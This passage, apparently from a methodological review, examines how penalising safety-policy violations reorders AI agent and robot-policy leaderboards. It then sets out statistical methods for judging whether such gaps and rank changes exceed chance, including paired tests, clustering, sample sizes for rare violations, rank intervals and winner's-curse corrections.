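The safety limits are another source of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with six moderate changes to the limits on force, movement, tilt and torque. Averaged over their three safety measures, tau between the new and original rankings was 0.84. Halving the force limit lowered tau for the share of safe episodes to 0.55. The physics simulator may also measure brief impacts inaccurately, so the force results are less certain than their precision suggests.

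Some kitchen tasks don't separate safe policies from unsafe ones. In one, the robot moves an object from a drawer to a counter, and every successful episode from all nine policies broke a rule. The rule may be too strict for that task, or the policies may all be bad at it. In either case, every policy scores zero on the task under a gate.

ST-WebAgentBench is an older example of a stable order. Levy and colleagues tested three web agents, all using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 375 tasks. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the before-and-after comparison is still useful.

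| Agent | Completed | Completed without breaking a policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

AgentWorkflowMemory failed to get the user's consent 37 times, compared with 4 times for WorkArena-Legacy. It still kept its lead because the two lost almost the same proportion of their successes, 41% and 42%, once all the policies counted. A ranking based only on consent failures would have looked very different.

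The order also held when an agent had to complete a task without a violation in all three attempts, although the scores fell to 5%, 3% and 2%. The paper is unclear about how many attempts the main scores are based on. It describes success as passing in any of three attempts but also says that each agent went through the suite once. The paper covers only three agents and gives no uncertainty intervals, so the unchanged order is weak evidence about agents in general.

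The order also stayed the same for the four robot policies in ForesightSafety-VLA and for the three agents in the Singapore institute's office tests. Unchanged rankings are easy to overlook because researchers rarely draw attention to them.

### Clinicians' preferences

The MOOVE study of medical answers is harder to compare with the others because it adjusts votes instead of task completion. More than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries took part. After Elhassan and colleagues reversed votes that contradicted the clinician's own safety or accuracy ratings, several more cautious models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. They chart the moves but don't name the models or count the pairs that changed order in the text.

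The adjustment probably affected few votes. In 5,168 comparisons with detailed ratings, clinicians preferred the answer they rated more harmful in 4.0% of cases and the one they rated less accurate in 2.1%. Reversing both kinds of vote would change between 4.0% and 6.1% of these votes, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

A few votes can change the order when models are close. GPT-OSS-120B leads the original ranking with a Bradley–Terry score of 0.82, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.73. With that gap, GPT-OSS would win about 52 of 100 direct votes, and Gemini would lead if three of those votes switched. Clinicians failed GPT-OSS on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for Gemini, so a close preference vote is a poor reason to choose between them.

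The evidence for a broader conflict between preference and safety is less reliable. Elhassan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between preference rank and the harmlessness failure rate. The measure compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. Since rank 1 is the most preferred model, this value would mean that more preferred models tend to fail more often.

Their published table doesn't reproduce that result. Its 12 models give a correlation of 0.06, which is almost no relationship. The text refers to 13 models, but the missing model can't explain the difference, because the correlation would stay above −0.2 wherever that model ranked. The correlation is also unstable with so few models, and removing GPT-OSS raises it to 0.38. The table therefore supports the claim that preference is a poor guide to harmlessness, but not the stronger claim that clinicians prefer the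 more harmful models.

Other figures in the paper don't fit together either. The harmlessness failure rate is 22% for shorter prompts and 37% for longer ones, yet no model in the table has a rate above 18%. An average over the same ratings couldn't be higher than every model's rate, so the two analyses must use different data unless the model missing from the table did extremely badly.

The models also answered different cases. Five of the 12 have results for heart-trace images, a task on which 87% of answers failed on accuracy. Those five have overall accuracy failure rates of 26% to 42%, while the other seven range from 0% to 18%. The difficulty of those images may explain much of the gap. Individual votes are fairer because each compares two answers to the same case, but the overall ranking combines votes on different mixtures of cases.

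Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their adjusted ranking context-dependent. The ranking shows that clinicians' safety ratings can change a preference leaderboard, but it can't establish which model is safest.

### When reversals occur

The table gives the results for task-based rankings. All of them use a gate except Princeton's, which uses subtraction with λ = 1. The raw lead is how many points ahead the overtaken model was before violations were counted.

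| Ranking | Systems | Pairs reversed | Largest raw lead overturned | Leader changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, retail | 3 | 1 of 3 | 7 points | no | gate includes service errors |
| Cao and colleagues, airline | 3 | 0 of 3 | none | no | only three models |
| Princeton, airline | 13 | 1 of 78 | 5 points | no | no joint counts |
| Zhou and colleagues, office work | 20 | at least 84 of 190 | 11 points | yes | an attack in every case |
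| Fan and colleagues, tabletop | 18 | 19 of 153 | 8 points | yes, by 0.2 points | many near-ties |
| Fan and colleagues, kitchen | 9 | 3 of 36 | 6 points | no | some unmatched episodes |
| Levy and colleagues, web tasks | 3 | 0 of 3 | none | no | three old agents |

High violation rates alone don't reorder a leaderboard. If r is the share of a model's completed runs that contain a violation, its gated score is S × (1 − r). When every model has the same r, the gate multiplies all the raw scores by the same number and leaves the order alone, even if most successes are unsafe. The earlier condition for model B to overtake model A can then be written as

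S_A / S_B < (1 − r_B) / (1 − r_A).

Counting violations reverses the order of two agents when the lower-ranked one keeps a larger share of its successes, by a ratio greater than the other's lead in raw score. In retail, Mistral completed 1.11 times as many runs as Kimi, but Kimi kept 44% of its successes and Mistral only 24%, a ratio of about 1.9, so Kimi easily moved ahead. AgentWorkflowMemory completed 1.3 times as many web tasks as WorkArena-Legacy, and both kept a little under 60% of their successes, so their order stayed the same.

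In AgentS4D, raw scores were close but violation rates varied widely. The best pairing completed only 1.13 times as many cases as the worst, but the share of completed runs that had no violation ranged from 7% to 50%. In the kitchen tests, raw scores varied more and violation rates varied less. The best robot policy succeeded 2.5 times as often as the worst, while the share of successes that had no violation ranged only from 44% to 62%.

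How close two raw scores must be for penalties to reverse their order therefore depends on how much the models differ in their share of unsafe successes. A lead of 7 points disappeared in retail, while a lead of 8 survived on the web tasks. In the tabletop tests, the models had fairly similar shares of unsafe successes, so most reversals occurred only when the gap was less than 2.3 points.

The results also depend on which models the researchers compared. A leaderboard of several strong models with nearly equal completion rates has many pairs that a small difference in violations can reverse. Adding much weaker models creates pairs that are unlikely to change order, which lowers the proportion of reversals without making the order of the top models any more stable.

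## Testing whether the gap between two adjusted scores exceeds chance

Many reversals in published rankings involve models only a few points apart, and another sample of tasks might have put those models in a different order. An evaluator judges whether a gap exceeds chance by comparing the gap with its standard error. For adjusted scores, the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty and on what the evaluator counts as a single independent observation.

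### Comparing two models task by task

The usual method is based on the paired difference, which is the difference between two models' scores on the same task, averaged over tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for ordinary benchmark scores, and it works the same way for adjusted ones:

1. Score every run with the chosen formula.
2. Average each model's runs at each task.
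3. On each task, subtract one model's average from the other's.
4. Average these differences over all the tasks to get the gap.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error.

If the 95% interval around the gap excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With few tasks, the interval must extend beyond the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side because the standard deviation is uncertain too. Comparing two agents on the Korean institute's six scenarios gives only six differences, so the interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side.

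Models A and B had 50 and 56 safe successes on the same 100 tasks. Suppose their results line up like this:

| | B: safe success | B: any other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe success** | 38 | 12 |
| **A: any other outcome** | 18 | 32 |

The difference is zero on 70 tasks, favors B on 18 and favors A on 12. B's lead is 6 points with a standard error of 5.5, so the interval runs from about −5 to 17. An evaluator with only the two totals would have to treat the models as independent, which gives a standard error of 7.0.

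Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for both models and others are easy for both. That shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which appears to be an arithmetic error. The paper uses that figure to estimate that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but under the same assumptions the number should be about 730.

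Some adjusted scores, such as the completion rate among clean runs or a harmonic mean, aren't averages over tasks. An evaluator can use the bootstrap for these. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates both models' scores, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. Each time a task is drawn, all its runs for both models should be included.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

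Running each task several times gives a better estimate of how a model does on that task, but it says nothing about other tasks. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

(variance between tasks + variance within a task / K) / n.

More runs per task reduce only the variance between runs of the same task. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. Treating each run as a separate task ignores this limit and makes the standard error too small.

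The choice of unit can determine whether models are statistically distinguishable. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on a knowledge test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as a separate unit, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they averaged the answers within each subject and used subjects as the units, several models overlapped. The average differences between models were the same in both analyses, and only the standard errors changed.

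The first analysis is valid for comparing the models on exactly those questions and prompts. But leaderboard readers usually want to know how a model will do on other work of the same kind, so the unit of analysis should be the task.

Tasks can also be related to each other, for example when a benchmark makes several versions of one scenario. The usual measure of the damage is the design effect,

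1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source. It gives the factor by which the variance grows compared with the same number of unrelated tasks. AgentS4D has 328 cases built from 76 underlying tasks, or about 4.3 each. If the paired differences had a ρ of 0.5, the design effect would be about 2.7, and the 328 cases would be worth about 120 independent ones.

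Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much related problems increase the spread of scores by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 math problems and scoring the same model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Related tasks aren't always this alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the standard deviation was only about a quarter higher for 40 tasks from two code repositories than for 40 random tasks.

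An evaluator can average related tasks before step 3, or use Miller's clustered standard error, which adds the correlation within each group to the variance. Both need many groups to work well. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Using an estimate of ρ from other data to widen the ordinary intervals raised coverage to 93–98%. A new safety benchmark seldom has such data, so it's better to write more scenarios than more variants.

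Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* uses only two tasks. Four models each tried once to break into a simulated business website and once to break into a simulated water plant, and received a safety score from 0 to 1. Ho estimates that 75% of the variance in scores came from differences between the models and 22% from models doing relatively better in one scenario than in the other. This gives a reliability coefficient of 0.87 out of 1, which looks high.

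The same variance estimates imply a standard error of about 0.12 for the difference between two models. Because there is so little data, this must be multiplied by 3.18, so a gap has to exceed 0.37 to be distinguished from chance. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini averaged 0.67 and the top two models averaged 0.84, a gap of 0.17 that is well within chance. Only Claude Haiku, at 0.36, trails the top two by more than the threshold. Ho rightly declines to treat the results as a leaderboard. The top two models also found only one and two of the 21 planted weaknesses, so their safety scores partly reflect how little they achieved.

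### How the penalty adds noise

Subtracting λ times the violation rate brings the uncertainty of that rate into the score. For a single run, the variance of the adjusted score is

Var(S − λv) = S(1 − S) + λ²v(1 − v) − 2λ(u − Sv).

The first term comes from completion, the second from violations, and the third from their covariance. If violations were independent of completion, the share of runs with both would be Sv, so u − Sv measures how far the actual share exceeds that. For A it is 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.025. A positive value lowers the variance slightly, because the penalty then falls more often on runs that earned completion credit.

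The penalty weight is squared in the second term, so that term soon dominates as the weight increases. The table shows B's lead over A with 100 runs of each model, assuming the two models are independent.

| λ | B's lead, in points | Standard error | Lead / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | −5 | 6.7 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 85 | 25.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 370 | 98.4 | 3.8 |

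A larger λ makes B's lead more convincing here, but only up to a point. As λ grows, completion matters less, and the ratio approaches 3.85, its value when only violation rates are compared. An 85-point lead therefore looks far stronger than it is, since the evidence for it is 25 runs with violations against 6.

With rare violations, a large λ can produce an impressive penalty from almost no evidence. Suppose two models have 200 runs each, one with 4 violations and the other with 2. At λ = 5 the penalties are 10 points and 5 points. The 5-point gap between them has a standard error of

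5 × √(0.02 × 0.98/200 + 0.01 × 0.99/200) = 0.061,

or about 6 points. A gap in penalties smaller than its own standard error could easily reverse two models whose raw scores are 3 points apart. Raising λ to 50 would multiply both the gap and the standard error by ten and leave the evidence exactly as weak.

Pairing the results by task still doesn't show that the gap exceeds chance. If the two models never broke a rule on the same task, then only the first broke a rule on four tasks and only the second on two. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 69% of the time. If the first model also broke a rule on both tasks where the second did, the models differ on only two tasks. Both count against the first model, but two tosses of a fair coin land the same way half the time.

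### How many runs rare violations require

Before running a benchmark, an evaluator can calculate how many runs a comparison needs. The usual targets are a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, called 80% power. For two violation rates, Miller's sample-size formula then reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁(1 − v₁) + v₂(1 − v₂)) / (v₁ − v₂)².

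Distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 independent runs per model. Most of the benchmarks discussed so far have only a few hundred tasks. With 200 runs per model and one model at 1%, the other model's rate would have to be about 6% for the test to have the same power.

Independent runs here are runs on 2,300 different tasks. Running 100 tasks 23 times each is almost as good if every task has a similar small risk of a violation. It is much worse if all the violations come from a few tasks that contain a trap, because the repeats then mainly measure how the models behave on those few. Evaluators can check this by counting how many different tasks produced violations.

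If a model has no observed violations, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model never breaks a rule. The rule of three instead gives an upper limit on the true violation rate. If that rate is v, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for v gives approximately 3/n. A model with no violations in 200 runs could therefore have a true rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At λ = 5, its true penalty could be as high as 7.5 points, although its measured penalty is zero.

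Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize Miller's reliance on the normal approximation for small benchmarks. They simulated models whose true accuracy was known and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, and good violation rates are close to 0%. Two standard alternatives are the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates under which the observed count would be unsurprising, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is somewhat too wide but guarantees at least the stated coverage.

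| Violations in 200 runs | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |

The exact limit of 1.8% for a clean record is higher than the rule of three's 1.5% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Wilson or Bayesian interval because they consider the exact one too cautious. But caution is arguably a good reason to choose the exact interval for a safety limit that a model must not exceed.

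For paired and clustered comparisons, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible rates and update it with the data. In their simulations, the normal approximation and the bootstrap both gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, even when adjusted for clusters. The main tests somewhat favored the Bayesian methods because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the analysis assumed, but further tests with mismatched assumptions mostly gave similar results.

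Their approach to scores that aren't simple averages also suits a safety-adjusted score. An evaluator adds 1 to each of the four outcome counts, draws many sets of plausible outcome rates from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, and calculates S − λv for each set. The added counts have little effect on the estimates for common outcomes but can distort those for rare ones. Because two of the four outcomes contain a violation, a model with no violations in 200 runs gets an estimated violation rate of about 1%, which lowers its score by about 5 points at λ = 5. When the penalty is large, the choice of added counts therefore needs as much thought as the choice of λ.

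### Mistral and Kimi in retail

The published rates allow a rough test of Mistral's 7-point raw lead over Kimi and Kimi's 11-point gated lead. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks, according to *Counsel* (2026) and *Lost in Simulation* (2026). If Cao and colleagues used all of them, their four runs per task make 460 runs per model.

The standard errors depend on how similar the results of a task's four runs are. Each model has the equivalent of 115 independent observations if the four runs always give the same result, and 460 if the runs are independent. Other figures in the study narrow this range.

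Mistral completed 46% of the tasks in all four runs, a measure of reliability that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced. If all four runs had given identical results, that share would equal Mistral's raw score of 68%. If the runs were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would be 0.68⁴, or 21%. Mistral completed 84% of the tasks at least once, so it failed 16% in every run and had mixed results on the remaining 38%. Each mixed task had one, two or three successes, so the variance between tasks can only fall within a small range. By this calculation, the 460 runs give about as much information about the raw scores as 170 to 230 independent runs would. The table treats the two models as independent.

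| Similarity of a task's four runs | Standard error, raw gap of 7 | Gap / standard error | Standard error, gated gap of 11 | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6.3 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| As the published figures imply | 4.6 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 3.4 to 3.9 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| Independent | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Kimi's lead on gated score is probably not due to chance, because it is about two standard errors even under the harshest assumption. Mistral's lead on raw score is unproven, because it would pass the test only if every run were independent, which the published figures rule out. Rounding doesn't change this, since a raw gap of 8 points would still be at most about 1.7 standard errors from zero.

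Pairing the scores by task might change the result. Both models handled the same customers and requests, so they probably found some of the same tasks hard. A correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5 in their task averages would bring the raw gap to 1.96 standard errors. That value is plausible, but nobody can calculate it from overall rates.

The five steps would give the correct standard error for both gaps if applied to a table with one row per task, showing how many of each model's four runs succeeded and how many succeeded without a violation. This would require no assumption about how similar the runs or the models are.

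### Testing for a true reversal

When two models change places, three claims are easy to confuse: A leads on raw score, B leads on adjusted score, and the order has truly reversed. The order has truly reversed if the models would still change places on an unlimited number of similar tasks. To show this, the raw gap and the adjusted gap must both be statistically distinguishable from zero, in opposite directions.

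An evaluator who named the expected direction in advance can use one-sided tests, which check only whether one particular model is better. Neuhof and Benjamini set up their comparisons this way. Each gap then needs to exceed about 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter threshold, because a reversal has to pass both. Evaluators do need a stricter threshold if they picked the pair because it had reversed, or if they are comparing many models at once.

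A statistically significant change in the gap does not show that the models' order reversed. Under a gate, the change is the difference in unsafe successes, u_A − u_B, which is 16 points for A and B. Suppose both models have an unsafe success on the same two of the 100 tasks, A alone on 18 and B alone on 2. The standard error is then 4.2 points, and the change is 3.8 standard errors from zero. This is strong evidence that A loses more than B when violations count. But A's true lead could be 20 points before the gate and 4 points after it, a 16-point change that leaves A ahead.

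The table shows the results of all three tests for A and B and for two published pairs. For A and B, the assumed counts are 50 tasks completed by both models, 20 by A alone and 10 by B alone. The last pair comes from the tabletop robot tests by Fan and colleagues. Its results are calculated as if the roughly 800 episodes per policy were independent, which probably overstates their certainty.

| Pair, raw leader first | Raw lead | Standard errors from zero | Gated lead of the other model | Standard errors from zero | Change in the gap | Standard errors from zero |
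|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 1.8 | 6 | 1.1 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Mistral and Kimi, retail | 7 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 11 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 18 | at least 2.8 |
| GR00T-N1.7 and π0-FAST | 7.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 9 | 4.6 |

The gap clearly changed for all three pairs, but no pair passes the test for a true reversal. Kimi may have been as good as Mistral before violations were counted, in which case the gate separated two equal models. GR00T-N1.7 was clearly ahead of π0-FAST on raw score, but the two are too close to rank after the gate.

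Failing the test doesn't show that the order stayed the same, because the invented benchmark is too small to tell. If the same pattern held on more tasks, an evaluator would need about 230 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming A's 10-point raw lead, and about 650 for B's 6-point lead on safe successes. With 230 tasks, the evaluator could usually confirm that A completes more tasks, but not which model completes more tasks safely.

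## Putting uncertainty on a whole ranking

The test for a true reversal covers one pair of models, but a leaderboard orders every pair. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a reader who looks for the biggest move is in effect comparing all of them. An evaluator therefore needs to know how certain each model's rank is and how much the whole order would change with a different set of tasks.

### Why ranks are less certain than scores

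Statisticians studied this problem in the 1990s, when British authorities were publishing league tables of schools and hospitals. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned that ranks are "particularly sensitive to sampling variability". They plotted exam results for 75 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. For about two-thirds of the pairs, the data couldn't show which institution was better.

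A model's rank is less certain than its score because it also depends on the other models' scores. If a model's score is two points too high, its rank may be correct or ten places too high, depending on how many other models score within those two points. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also saw this when they compared Scottish health boards. Using a statistical model that pulled each board's estimate toward the average made the estimates more accurate but the ranks more uncertain.

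Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, ranked 52 fertility clinics by live birth rate. The clinics did differ, since 18 had 95% intervals that excluded the national average. Even so, Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter. One clinic with 1,315 treatments could have ranked anywhere from 15th to 36th from the bottom. Another fell 22 places in a year because its birth rate dropped 4.2 points, a change that could have been due to chance.

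Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that such rankings can pick out extreme cases for further study but can't deliver a verdict on any one institution.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A rank interval is the range of ranks that the data leave open for a model. An evaluator can get one by testing every pair of models and counting the clear results. For M models,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models clearly better

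worst possible rank = M − number of models clearly worse.

The five invented models are ranked by safe successes on the same 100 tasks. B has 56, A has 50, C has 45, D has 30, and the very weak Model E has 5. For each pair, the table assumes a number of tasks that only one of the two models completed safely. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

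| Pair | Only the first succeeded | Only the second succeeded | Lead | Standard errors from zero | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 18 | 13 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| B and A | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| B and C | 21 | 10 | 11 | 2.0 | 0.048 |
| C and D | 23 | 8 | 15 | 2.8 | 0.006 |
| A and D | 26 | 6 | 20 | 3.8 | 0.0003 |
| B and D | 30 | 4 | 26 | 5.0 | under 0.0001 |

The other four pairs involve E, which trails every other model by more than five standard errors. If a difference with a p-value below 0.05 counts as clear, B is clearly better than C, D and E, so it ranks no lower than second. No model is clearly better than B, so its rank interval is 1 to 2.

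This threshold is too lenient for the ten pairwise tests among five models. If all five were equally good, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be about 29%. With 20 equally good models, it would be over 90%.

Holm's correction brings that chance back to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. C and D come seventh, and their p-value is below the threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so their difference is still significant. It would not be significant under the simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.005 for every pair. B and C come eighth, and their p-value of 0.048 is above the threshold of 0.05/3 = 0.017, so their difference is no longer significant.

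| Model | Safe successes | Rank interval, no correction | Rank interval, Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 56 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| A | 50 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 45 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After the correction, C could be the best of the five, although it trails B by 11 points.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for a related method that uses the correlations between scores. The method simulates many sets of random errors with the estimated sizes and correlations, and records the largest gap between any two errors in each set, measured in standard errors. The threshold for a clear difference is the value that 95% of these largest gaps fall below. For models with similar errors, the threshold is about 2.7 standard errors with five models and about 3.5 with 20. Adding models to a leaderboard can therefore widen the rank intervals of those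 already on it.

A user interested in a single model, chosen before seeing the results, needs only the comparisons that involve it. With five models, that lowers the threshold to about 2.4. An interval built with this threshold is correct at least 95% of the time for that model, but 20 such intervals could include one wrong one on average. A leaderboard that shows an interval for every model should use the stricter threshold, which covers all of them together.

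Some rankings pass even the strict version. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) ranks American commuting zones by economic mobility. The intervals are narrow for the 50 most populous zones but much less informative when the ranking includes every zone.

### Ranks on a new kind of task

Neuhof and Benjamini built their intervals for 15 models on the 57-subject knowledge test in the same way, with pairwise tests and Holm's correction. With subjects as the units, any of three models could have been fourth. The order also varied by subject. Questions on clinical knowledge separated the models into several groups, while those on virology hardly separated them.

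A model's average rank over all subjects may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on a new one. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) offers a two-step method for that case. The evaluator first computes each model's rank interval, from best to worst possible rank, on each group of tasks, such as a subject or a dataset. For each model, the evaluator then sorts the best possible ranks from all the groups and takes one near the low end, and sorts the worst possible ranks and takes one near the high end. If a new group comes from the same population as the old ones, the range between these two ranks contains the model's rank on the new group with a guaranteed minimum probability.

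That guarantee is weak when there are few groups. Each step has its own error rate, and the two add up. With N groups, the second error rate can't usefully be set below 2/(N + 1). For the Korean institute's six office scenarios, that is 2/7, or 29%, so with a 5% error rate in the first step the method could guarantee only 66%. A 90% guarantee, with the error split evenly between the steps, requires at least 39 groups. Neuhof and Benjamini's example has 44 models and 51 datasets, but they set the second error rate at 50%, so the guarantee is only 45%.

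### Looking at the ranking before the evaluation ends

All these intervals assume that the evaluator fixes the number of tasks in advance and looks at the results once. In practice, people watch the standings as results arrive and may stop when the order looks settled. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times during each evaluation. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the evaluations.

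Their alternative stays valid however often anyone checks the results. For each ordered pair of models, it tracks imaginary gamblers who, on every task, bet a fixed fraction of their money that the first model will outscore the second. A gambler who bets half gains 50% when only the first model succeeds, loses 50% when only the second does, and otherwise breaks even. If the first model is no better than the second, the chance that the gamblers' money reaches 20 times the original stake at any point in the evaluation is at most 5%, so checking more often doesn't raise the error rate above that limit.

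The method covers all the models together by starting with every possible ordering, including ties. It discards an ordering once the bets that should fail if that ordering is true have grown, on average, to 20 times their stake. A model's possible ranks are those it holds in the remaining orderings. Five models have 541 orderings and eight have 545,835, so listing them all is practical only up to about eight models. On longer leaderboards, integer programming can find the same clear differences between models without the full list, while a faster shortcut may find fewer of them.

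Being able to stop at any time reduces precision somewhat. With Khosravi and Huo's default bet sizes, the bets on C against D finish at about 14 times their stake, which is too little to separate even a single pair, although the same data passed Holm's test. The loss was small in their own experiments, where a planned check halfway through the evaluation separated about as many pairs as the strongest conventional method.

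The method requires a fixed list of models and a random task order, so it doesn't cover a leaderboard that keeps adding new models. It also requires scores between 0 and 1. Under subtraction with λ = 5, a run scores between −5 and 1. Rescaling that range shrinks the difference between a completed task and a failed one to a sixth of a point, so evidence about completion would build up slowly.

### The inflated top score

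The model in first place is usually somewhat worse than its score suggests, because the top score tends to reflect good luck as well as ability. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, each attempting 500 tasks. The winner scores 51.5% on average, although its true rate averages only 50.3%, and the weaker model wins 43% of the time.

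They estimate the inflation in the winner's score on a real leaderboard by resampling its tasks. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, they draw 268 at random with replacement, rank the models on that sample, and measure how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They average this excess over 5,000 samples and multiply it by √(268/500), because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy.

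The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs with results for 173 models as of February 2026. Two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

The ranks are also uncertain. The tied leaders each have a rank interval of 1 to 6, and the two models tied for ninth each have an interval of 5 to 21. Xu and colleagues then group models into tiers, starting at the top and adding the next model as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The top tier contains 13 models, whose intervals all include rank 6.

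These are 80% intervals, narrower than the usual 95%. At 95% the top tier grows to 24 models, and at 99% to 29. Two models in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, and a direct test might still separate them.

Short benchmarks inflate the top score more. Xu and colleagues examined 14 leaderboards, and the two with only 50 tasks had corrections of 3.1 and 3.9 points. Only two of the 14 leaderboards had a single model in the top tier.

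When Xu and colleagues picked the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. The correction can be too large when the leader is far ahead. With a true gap of 10 points between two models, it subtracted about 0.18 points on average from a score that needed almost no correction. It also accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation between repeated runs or errors by a judge.

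A heavy safety penalty should make the inflation of the winner's score worse because it adds noise, though Xu and colleagues don't study such penalties. If ten models were exactly as good as B, with 100 runs each and independent results, the apparent winner's raw score would be about 7.5 points too high on average. Under subtraction with λ = 5, the winner's score would be about 20 points too high on average, when each model's true score is 30. The same selection effect applies to the model that climbs the most places after violations are counted, since readers notice it because of its large move.

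### Resampling both rankings

To see how certain a reordering is, an evaluator can resample the tasks and rebuild both rankings each time:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of tasks as large as the benchmark, keeping related tasks together.
2. Calculate every model's raw and adjusted scores on the sample, and rank the models by each.
3. For every pair, record whether the two rankings disagree about which model is ahead. Count a tie in either ranking as half a disagreement.
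4. Record Kendall's tau between the two rankings.
5. Repeat a few thousand times.

With the counts assumed in the previous section, A and B would switch order between the two rankings in about 83% of the samples. A would lead both in another 14%, and B would lead both in the remaining 3%.

This pair failed the test for a true reversal despite the 83%. Neither that figure nor the remaining 17% is a p-value. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal, whereas resampling treats the observed gap as the true gap. B leads on safe successes in about 86% of samples, but if the two models were equally good, 27% of such experiments would still show one of them leading in at least 86% of samples. Resampling frequencies are useful for showing which parts of a ranking are fragile, but an evaluator still needs the two-model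 test to claim that a particular pair has truly reversed.

Resampling is least reliable when models are truly tied. Two equally good models almost never get the same score, and the chance gap between their scores carries over into each new sample. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, rank intervals from resampling contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Intervals from pairwise tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases. Because of this problem with ties, Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the benchmark has. The extra noise in a smaller sample obscures small gaps, but it can also hide real ones.

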